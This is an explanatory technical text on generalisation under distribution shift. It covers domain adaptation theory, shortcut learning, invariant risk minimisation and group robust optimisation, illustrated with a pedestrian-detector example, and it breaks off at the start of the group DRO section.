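# Generalisation beyond the training distribution, and the move from single-task to general-purpose AI systems

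## What it means to generalise beyond the training data

In machine learning, a computer finds a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. This rule, called a model, is useful only if it also gives correct answers on cases that were not among the examples. Researchers call this generalisation. Textbook theory mostly covers the easier form of the problem, in which the new cases come from the same source as the examples. In real use, they often come from a different one. For example, hospitals replace their scanners, and a car maker that gathered its data in June sells cars that people drive in December.

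The problem has grown as AI systems have taken on more tasks. Engineers used to build a separate system for each job. Now a single system can translate a contract or debug a program, and people use it in ways its makers never had in mind. When it succeeds, it may have applied a learned rule to a new kind of case, or its enormous training data may have already included similar cases. It is often hard to tell which, and much of the argument about how general these systems are depends on the answer.

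Suppose a car maker wants a program that detects pedestrians in the road from front-camera images. Its engineers collect a hundred thousand images and pay people to label them. Because the test drivers work office hours, 95% of the images show daylight. The car maker then installs the program in cars that people drive at night.

### Distribution, risk and training

The training distribution P is the probability distribution that the training examples come from. It gives a probability p(x, y) to each pair of an image x and its correct label y. Nobody can write P down for street scenes, and the engineers only have a sample from it.

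A loss ℓ measures how bad a single answer is, for instance 0 if right and 1 if wrong. The risk of a model f is its average loss over a whole distribution:

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) from P.

Since P is unknown, training uses the sample instead. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the formal name for ordinary training, picks the model f with the lowest average loss on the n examples in the sample, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

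Suppose the trained model errs on 1% of daytime images and 20% of night images. Its risk is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%, which looks low. Someone who drives only after dark gets a wrong answer from the same model on one image in five, because all the weight in their average falls on night images. During training, reducing the daytime error by one percentage point lowers the average nineteen times as much as the same reduction at night, so ERM gives little weight to night errors.

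Night scenes at least occur in this training distribution, so they lie in its support, the set of inputs it can produce with non-zero probability. If the engineers never drove in snow, snow scenes lie outside the support and the data contain no labels for them.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the risk on Q, the distribution met in use, as the risk on the training distribution P plus a term for the change in distribution: R(f, Q) = R(f, P) + Δ. Classical theory concerns how closely the average loss on a sample matches R(f, P), and the match improves as the sample grows. More data from P, such as another million daytime images, need not reduce Δ. Nothing can be said about Δ without assuming some relation between P and Q, though error bounds based on such assumptions do exist.

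People use "generalise" for achievements of quite different difficulty. A classifier trained to detect pedestrians in daytime street photographs may be given a new photograph of a sunny street, which comes from the training distribution. It may be given a photograph of a street at night, where the task is the same but the data have shifted. Or it may be given a new task, such as predicting whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. Nobody labelled any image for that task, and a plain classifier has no output for the answer. New tasks are feasible only for systems that can take in a description of the task, or a few examples of it, at the time of use.

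In psychology, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) draw a slightly different distinction in their review of work on people and machines. They separate generalisation within a known feature space from "out-of-category" generalisation, where a learner applies an abstract pattern to a new kind of material. For example, seven-month-old infants who have heard syllables in an ABA order recognise that order in syllables they have never heard. By the definitions above, this is an old task on new inputs, but it requires more of the learner than a new photograph of a familiar street does, so how far the data have shifted matters as much as whether they have shifted.

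### What can shift

The joint probability factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and the standard names for distribution shift depend on which factor changes and which stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a rainy month brings more images of wet roads, but a person standing on a wet road is still labelled a pedestrian.

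Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. During school holidays, for example, there are fewer pedestrians on the streets, but they look the same as before. This can cause more errors than one might expect. Suppose a blurred shape is four times as likely to appear in an image with a pedestrian as in one without. If one image in five contains a pedestrian, an image with the shape has a 50% chance of containing one. If only one image in a hundred does, the chance is about 4%. A model that learned the old frequency will therefore raise false alarms throughout the holidays.

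Concept shift means that p(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, the car maker may decide that people on electric scooters, whom its labellers used to mark as vehicles, now count as pedestrians. A model trained on the old labels will then misclassify them, even in images nearly identical to those it was trained on.

Zhao adds subpopulation shift, in which the task stays the same but the mixture of groups changes, as in a move from 5% night driving to 100%. Zhao also warns that the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the factor assumed to be stable is stable. In the running example, the change from day to night is covariate shift only for images clear enough to show by themselves whether a pedestrian is present. A nearly black frame comes from a covered lens by day, when there is probably nobody in the road, but from an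 unlit street at night, when there may well be somebody. The right probability therefore differs even though the input is the same.

So far the program only predicts, so its output for one test image doesn't affect which image comes next. Once the engineers connect it to the steering, its outputs affect what the camera sees, and Q therefore depends on the model. A small error takes the car towards the kerb, the camera then shows the road from an angle that careful human drivers seldom produced, and another error becomes more likely. Systems that only answer questions have a slower version of this loop. Zhao notes that their outputs influence users, who adapt their prompts, and that automated evaluators shape later training data.

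### Interpolation and extrapolation

The simple description of models as doing well between their data points (interpolation) and badly outside them (extrapolation) is reasonable when there is one input variable, but with thousands it is wrong, or at least needs considerable revision.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used the usual geometric definition, in which a new point counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training points. For dots on paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. They cite a theorem for N points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100 the threshold is about eleven trillion points. A colour image of 32 by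 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, for which the threshold is a 459-digit number. CIFAR, a standard collection of such images, has 50,000 for training. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that in high dimensions nearly all the volume of a body is close to its boundary. New points therefore land outside the hull even when they come from the same distribution as the training data.

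Balestriero and colleagues also measured real photographs, which are not spread uniformly through a ball. In pixel space, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially with the number of pixels considered. They then tested whether a trained network rearranges images so that test images fall inside the hull. They used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and randomly chose coordinates from its 512-dimensional internal representation. With 10 coordinates, 90% of the ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. By this definition, networks that classify such images well are extrapolating nearly all the time, so the definition can't be used to tell their successes from their failures.

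Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric argument but disputes the choice of coordinates. If training points lie on a circle, their convex hull is a polygon, and any new point on the circle falls outside it, however many training points there are. But each point can also be described by a single number, its angle, and by that measure the new point lies between two training points. Bonnasse-Gahot looked for similar low-dimensional coordinates in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The study compressed the 128 activations of the last hidden layer through a narrow bottleneck, reconstructed them, and checked whether the network still classified as well as before. Eight dimensions were enough, sometimes four, and in those dimensions almost all test images lay inside the convex hull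 of the training images.

Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They applied eight popular dimension-reduction methods to the corners of a hypercube, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others. The resulting plots did not preserve this property, and the points looked like interpolation. The same objection partly applies to Bonnasse-Gahot's work, because a bottleneck that preserves the network's accuracy may not preserve its geometry.

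The more useful result in Bonnasse-Gahot's paper is that distance to the nearest training example was a better predictor than hull membership of whether the network got an image right. This result holds whoever is right about the hull. The two could be compared directly because, with a bottleneck of 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull. The network was usually right about images just outside the hull but close to a training image, but not about images inside the hull that were far from any training image. The networks were small and the data easy, and the pattern did not hold for some measures of distance in one combination of network and dataset, which performed poorly anyway.

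### Beyond what, and how far

A claim that a model works "beyond its training data" is vague until someone states which distribution they mean and how they measure distance from it. This is easy in artificial problems, where everyone can agree on what "outside" means. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025) tests methods that recover the equation of a surface from sample points. It fits them on inputs between −5 and 5 along each axis, then tests them on the bands from −10 to −5 and from 5 to 10. Many of the recovered equations are accurate inside the fitted range but wrong outside it.

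How far an image is from the training data depends largely on how distance is measured. Compared pixel by pixel, a street at midnight is very far from the same street at noon, while a bus carrying a life-size poster of a pedestrian is very close to a bus with a real pedestrian in front of it. A useful measure would reflect the differences that matter for the task, but defining one requires a good model of the task, which is what the system was being trained to learn.

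A question can be answerable even when it lies far from the training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested learners on a radial chirp, a wave whose ripples change their spacing with distance from the centre. Once a learner had recovered the exact rule, the training data alone determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant test queries. Ensembles of neural networks gave confident wrong answers on those same queries, and distance-based uncertainty estimates ranked them as the most uncertain of all. This result covers one synthetic function and assumes the learner already has the right family of rules. Rocha and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that a model generalises out of distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. That seems to require perfection. A pedestrian detector that is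 right on 97% of night images would still be useful to drivers, even though it has no exact model of streets.

### When the training data are most of the web

The road classifier's engineers can list its training set, but a large language model is trained to continue text from a vast crawl of the internet, so its training data has no such clear boundary. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), a paper on spotting unfamiliar inputs to such models, describes the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data as having become "blurry". Thalmann and Schulz, writing from psychology, similarly say that generalisation gets harder to separate from experience as training corpora grow.

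Zhao models this broad first training, pretraining, as a weighted mixture of many sources, Σ αⱼPⱼ. The mixture helps because fewer targets are foreign to it. But developers seldom control or publish its exact make-up, so nobody can say exactly which distributions it covers, and a model can look robust because a test resembles something in the mixture. Researchers therefore have to argue statistically that a test set is out-of-distribution. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text together, estimates how far its test material overlaps in meaning with the training corpora of open-source models. It concludes, at 95% confidence, that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least 90% of those models. It then uses this estimate as a premise in its argument about closed models, whose corpora were not available to inspect.

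When a model is trained in several stages, whether a request is in or out of distribution depends on which stage is meant. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on a smaller set of good answers, then adjust it using people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Zhao calls this last step a "second layer of generalization", since what the model learns from the comparisons has to carry over to answers unlike the ones compared. Suppose the raters saw only short replies to everyday questions. A request for a long report on drug interactions may then be in distribution for pretraining, which included thousands of pages on pharmacology, but out of distribution for the comparison stage, where the model learned when to admit doubt.

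Zhao treats a language model benchmark as a joint distribution over prompts, formats and scoring rules, and real use can differ from the benchmark in any of the three. A model that can answer a question in a familiar layout may fail when the same question appears in an unfamiliar one.

### Single-task, multi-task and general-purpose systems

A single-task system, like the pedestrian detector, learns one mapping. A multi-task system performs several tasks that its designers chose in advance, with training data for each. For example, the same network might also read speed limits and find lane markings. A general-purpose system performs many tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for, and the user specifies which one to do.

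The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the legal definition in Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act, as it stood in July 2025. Under this definition, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" however its provider markets it, and can form part of many downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

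Since "significant generality" is hard to check, the European Commission added a rule of thumb that a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission concedes that the amount of computation is an "imperfect proxy", and its *General FAQ* says the criterion is "not an absolute rule". For example, under the guidelines, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it produces text and so meets both conditions. The guidelines also exclude models that only play chess or only simulate the weather, whatever their size.

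The Act's definition doesn't specify how a model acquired its range of tasks. A model trained on worked examples of ten thousand tasks could meet the definition and still fail at a task outside that set. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), writing while the law was still in draft, considered four ways of using "distinct tasks" to tell general-purpose systems from fixed-purpose ones: quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence. A system could score well on quantity and performance just because its training data covered many tasks. Adaptability and emergence are much harder to achieve that way, because they concern tasks that a system takes up later or that its developers never planned.

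## What can be guaranteed when the data change

The engineers in the running example have no labelled snow scenes. For any rule that fits their training data, there is a second rule that gives the opposite answer on every snow scene and the same answer everywhere else. Both rules have the same training loss, however many snow-free images the engineers collect. Anyone who prefers the first rule is relying on an assumption, such as that people look much the same in snow as in rain.

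Without such an assumption, no learning method is guaranteed to do well on snow scenes. Any answer a trained program gives on a snow scene is right under one of the two rules and wrong under the other. Its error rates under the two rules therefore add up to 100%, so under at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss. Theorists call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) bases its proofs on this argument, which holds however many unlabelled snow images the learner has.

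Most of the theory concerns domain adaptation, where engineers have labelled examples from a source domain S and want a model for a target domain T. They usually also have inputs from the target domain, but few or no labels for them. In the notation used so far, S is the training distribution P, and T is the distribution Q on which the model is used.

### Reweighting the examples

Covariate shift allows a real guarantee if the source also covers every input that the target can produce. Let L(x) be the average loss of a model f on input x. The correct answers for x are the same in both domains, so L(x) is the same too. The risk on the target is

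R(f, T) = Σₓ p_T(x) L(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by p_S(x) gives

R(f, T) = Σₓ p_S(x) · [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] · L(x) = E_S[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], with w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x).

The last expression is an average over the source, so engineers can estimate it from labelled source examples if they weight each one by w(x), a method called importance weighting.

Suppose a rival car maker's training data are 90% day and 10% night images, and its detector errs on 2% of day images and 30% of night images. The detector's risk on the training distribution is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. Customers do half their driving by day and half at night, so the weights are 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, for a day image and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a night image. The weighted risk is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 30%, or about 16%. The engineers can calculate this without labelling any images from customers' cars. They can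 also use the weights in training, where each night image counts as much as nine day images.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. If only one training image in a thousand showed night, each night image would need a weight of 500. In a set of 100,000 images, 100 night images would determine half of the result. By the standard formula for weighted averages, the whole set would be about as informative as 400 equally weighted images.

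For snow, p_S(x) is zero, so the weight is undefined. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), such gaps in coverage are typical of high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning.

The engineers also have to trust that the labels have stayed the same, which they may be unable to check from their data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues illustrate this with inputs on a line from 0 to 1 and a learner that can only choose a threshold, labelling everything below it 1 and everything above it 0. In one version of their example, the source is uniform, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and the target lies entirely between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, since that misclassifies only 10% of the source, and so labels the whole target 0. Reweighting ignores everything below 0.9, so it moves the threshold to 1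 and labels the whole target 1.

Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. The learner gets the same labelled source data and unlabelled target data in both cases. The second case, which may look like plain concept shift, can satisfy covariate shift if the source and target points between 0.9 and 1 are interleaved and never coincide.

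### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, take a different approach. They let the labels differ between domains and do not require the source to cover the target. Let H be the set of rules that the learner can choose from, each giving a yes-or-no answer. For every rule h in H, they proved that

R(h, T) ≤ R(h, S) + ½ d(S, T) + λ,

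where d is the HΔH-divergence. Their full statement adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

R(h, S) is the rule's error on the source. The divergence compares how often two rules in H disagree on the source and on the target. They might disagree on 10% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs, a gap of 40 percentage points. Half the HΔH-divergence is the largest such gap over all pairs of rules in H. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, R(h, S) + R(h, T), that any single rule in H achieves.

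To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the lowest combined error. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree. That share is at most the share of source inputs on which they disagree plus half the divergence. The two rules can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so the source share is at most R(h, S) + R(h*, S). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

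The rival's detector has a source error of 4.8%. If H contains two rules that agree on every day scene and disagree on every night scene, half the divergence is 40%. Suppose the best single rule errs on 1% of day images and 5% of night images. Its source error is then 1.4% and its target error 3%, which add up to a λ of 4.4%. The three terms sum to a bound of 49.2%, while the detector's true target error is 16%. The bound is loose because it allows for a detector that handles night scenes as badly as any rule in H could.

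Engineers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled source and target images by training a classifier to tell which domain each image came from. The estimate is 2 × (1 − a − b), where a and b are the shares of source and target images that the classifier gets wrong. If the domains are indistinguishable, a and b add up to 1 and the estimate is zero. In the car example, the best possible classifier labels day images "source" and night images "target". It gets 10% of source images and 50% of target images wrong, so the estimate is 0.8, and half of that is the 40% above.

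This procedure can miss a difference between the domains because training may not find the best domain classifier. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that their own estimate was therefore only a lower limit on the divergence, while a valid bound needs an upper limit. The choice of H also matters. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of two intermingled sets of points that a linear classifier could not separate but a nonlinear one separated fairly well. A richer H tends to raise the divergence, but it may also lower λ by including a better joint rule.

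There is no similar trick for λ, because it includes an error on the target, which can't be measured without target labels. Suppose the car maker changes how it labels scooter riders, and 3% of the images in each domain show a scooter rider and nobody else. Any single rule is wrong about each of those images in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 3%. The unlabelled images look the same as they did before the change. As Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues remark, someone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source model.

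### Making two domains look alike

Engineers can change how a network represents the streets through adversarial feature alignment, which trains three networks together. The first turns each image into features, a list of numbers. The second learns from labelled source images to predict the label from those features. The third, the discriminator, is a domain classifier like the one above, but it takes the features as input. Training adjusts the first network to make the label predictor more accurate and the discriminator less accurate. Once the discriminator does no better than chance, the estimated divergence between the source and target features is close to zero.

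Giving every image the same features would fool the discriminator, but the label predictor would then fail on the source data. Researchers hoped that low source error and well-aligned features would together guarantee low target error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that they do not, using an example with only one input variable.

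In their example, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 below. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 above. A rule that assigns label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect in both domains, so λ can be zero. If the feature is x + 1 for source inputs and x − 1 for target inputs, both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can tell them apart. But the source input −0.2, with label 1, and the target input 1.8, with label 0, now share the feature 0.8, and the same conflict occurs at every feature value. Any rule based on the feature is therefore right in one domain exactly where it is wrong in the other, so a source error of 2% means a target error of 98%. The bound still holds, but λ has risen from 0 to 1, so the bound no longer rules out any target error.

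A different alignment, with 2 − x as the feature for target inputs, would have matched the domains just as perfectly and matched the labels too. The discriminator can't help choose between the two alignments because it never uses target labels.

Alignment also causes errors when the labels differ in frequency between domains. Suppose half the source images contain a pedestrian but only 10% of target images do. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the detector reports a pedestrian equally often in both. Its error rate in each domain is at least the gap between how often it reports a pedestrian and how often one is present. A detector that reports one in half the images is therefore wrong on at least 40% of target images, and whatever the reporting rate, the source and target error rates add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower limit that also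 covers imperfect alignment, but it is weaker and gives only about 7% here.

They then trained such networks to transfer digit recognition between three image collections with different digit frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose quickly within ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory, although the experiment doesn't isolate unequal label frequencies as the cause. Engineers without target labels therefore have no obvious way to know when to stop training.

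### How much the engineers would need to know

The bound gives a useful guarantee only when both the divergence and λ are small. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can give such a guarantee with just one of these conditions, even if covariate shift also holds. In one of their examples, the learner again chooses a threshold. Source points lie at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, all with label 0, and target points lie at 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, all with label 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both domains. The divergence is tiny because any stretch of the line contains about the same share of each set. Yet the best rule for the source is wrong on almost every target point.

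The same is true of photographs, because two cameras almost never record the same grid of pixels. Assuming that the same image keeps the same label is therefore of little use unless we also assume that similar images tend to have the same label.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the problem can remain hard even when the engineers know a great deal. Suppose a city has N distinct street scenes. The source contains all of them equally often, and the target contains only half. All the scenes in the target have the same label, and the rest have the opposite label. The engineers know all this, but not which scenes are in the target or which label those scenes have.

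One labelled target image would settle the matter. Without it, the engineers need a scene that appears in both their labelled source sample and their unlabelled target sample. As in the birthday problem, such an overlap is unlikely until the samples contain roughly √N scenes. Importance weighting would solve the problem by giving scenes in the target a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 0, but it is hard to find out which scenes get which weight.

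Redko and colleagues give the theorem's exact formula. To keep the target error within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, the two samples together need at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N) examples, where N is the number of possible inputs. If ε and δ are both 10% and there are a trillion possible scenes, that is about 775,000 examples. If the inputs are colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the required number of examples has nearly 3,700 digits. A second theorem assumes that labels change only gradually between similar inputs, but it still requires more than 10²³ examples for 100 input variables and a moderate limit on how fast labels change.

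These are worst cases, and real street scenes are far more orderly than arbitrary grids of pixels. Ben-David and Urner also found conditions under which adaptation succeeds with mostly unlabelled data. Their algorithm divides the space of inputs into small boxes, discards labelled source examples from boxes that contain no target examples, and trains on the rest. It works if nearby inputs share a label, the source covers the target well enough, and H contains a suitable rule. The labelled sample can then be about as small as in ordinary learning, but the number of unlabelled examples needed for the guarantee still grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

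Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call the classical bounds "overly pessimistic" and study the average case instead. They assume a known probability distribution over possible combinations of source, target and labelling rule. The best learner then gives each target input its most probable label given the data. Suppose that, even with unlimited source data, a half-buried shape in the snow has an 80% chance of being a person. The best answer is "pedestrian", which will be wrong for 20% of such shapes on average. If the two labels are equally probable, the error is 50%, as in the no-free-lunch argument. This approach describes typical difficulty more realistically, but it requires an initial distribution, which nobody has for street scenes.

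### What the bounds are good for

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews. They trained linear classifiers on word counts to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with clothing as the target and other products as sources. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing was already above one half, so the bound was higher than the error rate from guessing and useless as a numerical guarantee. But sources further away by this measure did lead to higher error on clothing reviews, so the estimate still helped to rank the sources.

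The theory can also be used to decide how much weight to give a large source sample when combining it with a few labelled target examples. For values chosen to resemble the review data, the best weight on the source fell to zero once there were about 3,130 labelled target examples. Beyond that point, according to the bound, even unlimited source data does more harm than good. In the experiments, too, target data alone gave the best results once there were enough of them.

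For a single known target, a small labelled test set is usually more informative than any of these bounds. By labelling 400 randomly chosen images from customers' cars, the rival car maker could estimate its 16% error to within about four percentage points, whereas the bound only showed that the error was below 50%. Real models also tend to behave more regularly than the worst case allows, and their accuracy on shifted images often rises in step with their accuracy on images like those they were trained on.

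The developer of a general-purpose system has a harder problem, because there is no single target to sample from. Training on many sources partly makes up for this. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues extended their bound to this case and showed that a weighted mixture of sources can be closer to the target than any one source is. For someone who does half their driving at night, a day-only source and a night-only source can each have a half-divergence of 50%, while an equal mixture of the two has a half-divergence of zero. But a mixture cannot supply conditions, such as snow, that are missing from all of its sources.

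There must also be one rule that works well across the whole mixture. No rule can do this if two sources give different labels to the same input, as when one labels scooter riders as pedestrians and the other labels them as vehicles. Adding an instruction to the input that states which convention to use removes the conflict, because the image and the instruction together have only one correct answer.

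## Why trained networks learn rules that fail elsewhere

Many rules can fit the same training data, and the error bounds don't predict which of them a network will learn. Suppose the car maker's test drivers saw most pedestrians at zebra crossings. A program that reports a pedestrian whenever it detects white stripes on the road would be right about most of the training images, and about most of the test images too if the engineers took them from the same drives. But it would miss a child who steps out between two parked cars.

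Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule a shortcut if it does well on data like the training data but relies on a correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere. In their simplest example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network learned a rule about position, so it easily classified new images with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere.

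At least three rules correctly separate the moons from the stars in this training set. One uses shape, another uses position, and another counts white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. People expect the answer to depend on shape, but nothing in the training images marks shape as the intended rule. All of these rules also work on a test set from the training distribution, so a high test score can't show which one the network has learned. To find out, researchers have to break the correlations between shape, position and size. Varying the sizes makes the pixel-counting rule fail, and moving the shapes makes the position rule fail.

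Such correlations also occur naturally in real photographs. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass, and then fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate. Suppose 80% of scans from one hospital show pneumonia, compared with 2% from another. A rule that predicts pneumonia for every scan from the first hospital and for none from the second would classify 89% of an equal mixture correctly, without using any sign of disease. Adding a million more scans from the same two hospitals would not make the token less informative.

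### Why training settles on the shortcut

If several rules have the same training loss, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) doesn't determine which one the network learns. That depends on the network's inductive bias, which comes partly from how training works. Training starts from random parameters and makes many small changes, each of which reduces the loss a little. A simple feature that predicts the label starts to reduce the loss early, and once the loss is close to zero, there is little pressure to learn anything else. Researchers call the resulting preference for simple features "simplicity bias".

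Shah, Tamuly and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of simplicity bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each image, so that a zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck. Either half was enough to classify the image. The trained networks were almost perfectly accurate, but when the researchers shuffled the digits among the images, accuracy fell to about 50% because the networks had ignored the photographs.

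A network's design affects which rules are simple for it to learn. The network in the star-and-moon example had separate parameters for every pixel, which made position easy to use. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken that shortcut. But small filters are good at detecting textures such as fur or bark, so this design may encourage shortcuts based on them.

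Networks with the same design and training data can still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy was almost identical on ordinary test images but varied much more on some kinds of degraded image, such as pixelated ones. The researchers call this underspecification, because the training procedure and the usual test don't determine which of many equally accurate models the developer gets. A car maker that trains several copies of a detector and keeps the one with the best ordinary test score may therefore be choosing almost at random among models that behave differently in fog.

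### Coloured MNIST

Shortcuts can arise from a preference for simple rules, but also because the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended rule does. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built a dataset with such a shortcut from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that even a perfect reading of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of images in the test domain.

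| Rule | Accuracy in training domain 1 | Accuracy in training domain 2 | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

ERM pools the two training domains, where colour is right 85% of the time if the domains are equally large. Colour is right and shape is wrong in about 21% of the pooled images (0.85 × 0.25), while shape is right and colour is wrong in about 11% (0.15 × 0.75). When the cues disagree, colour is therefore nearly twice as likely to be right, so the most accurate rule always follows colour, even if the network can use both cues.

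More data and better optimisation would only bring the network closer to this rule. Choosing shape lowers training accuracy by ten percentage points here, whereas it would not have lowered it in the star-and-moon example. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with ERM, its accuracy in the test domain was about 17%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Looking for a rule that is stable across domains

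The training data do contain a hint that colour is unreliable, since its accuracy differs between the two domains. ERM discards this hint by pooling them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, uses it. IRM divides the model into a part Φ that turns the image into features and a final classifier w that turns the features into an answer. It then solves

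minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ R(w∘Φ, Pₑ), subject to w ∈ argmin_v R(v∘Φ, Pₑ) for every training domain e.

The constraint requires a single classifier w to be the best one in each domain for the features Φ extracts. Suppose Φ extracts only the colour, and the loss rewards accurate probabilities. The best classifier then assigns a probability of 80% to the label that matches the colour in one domain and 90% in the other, so no single w satisfies the constraint. If Φ extracts the shape, the best probability is 75% in both domains, and one classifier is enough. With a loss that only counts errors, however, "follow the colour" would be the best classifier in both domains, so colour would also satisfy the constraint.

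This constraint is hard to impose on a large network, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

minimise over f: Σₑ [ R(f, Pₑ) + λ · (∂R(s·f, Pₑ)/∂s at s = 1)² ].

Here f produces a score, and multiplying it by s makes the model more or less confident. If a change in confidence would reduce the loss in some domain, the derivative there isn't zero and the objective adds a penalty. A colour rule that is always 85% confident is too confident in the first domain and not confident enough in the second. With the usual logarithmic loss, its penalties add up to about 0.015 before multiplication by λ, while its total loss is about 0.28 lower than that of the shape rule. The objective therefore favours shape over that colour rule only when λ is above about 19. With a suitable setting, the IRM network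 reached about 67% in the test domain.

The engineers must know which domain each example came from, though they don't need to know which cue is misleading. The strength of the misleading cue must also differ between domains. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both training domains, IRM would not have stopped the network from relying on it.

Two training domains may also be too few for invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to exclude unreliable cues. Suppose a pedestrian detector can use two such cues, the brightness of shop windows and the amount of pavement in view. In one city, the window score averages +1 in images with a pedestrian and −1 in images without, while the pavement score averages +3 and −3. In another city, the two cues swap averages. IRM would reject either cue alone. But their sum averages +4 and −4 in both cities, so if its scatter is also the same in both,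 IRM cannot distinguish it from a stable cue such as the outline of a human body, and keeps it because it lowers the loss. The sum would then mislead the detector in a third city where both cues are reversed, and only training images from such a city would have exposed the problem.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved a general version of this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their linear model, IRM can fail unless there are more training domains than unreliable features, and photographs have many features. For nonlinear networks, they constructed a model that almost satisfies IRM's objective on the training domains but behaves like an ERM model on data sufficiently different from them. The constructed model uses the reliable features on inputs typical of the training data and the unreliable ones on all other inputs.

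### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, requires different information. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues divide the training data into groups and minimise the risk on whichever group has the highest:

minimise over f: max over g of R(f, P_g).

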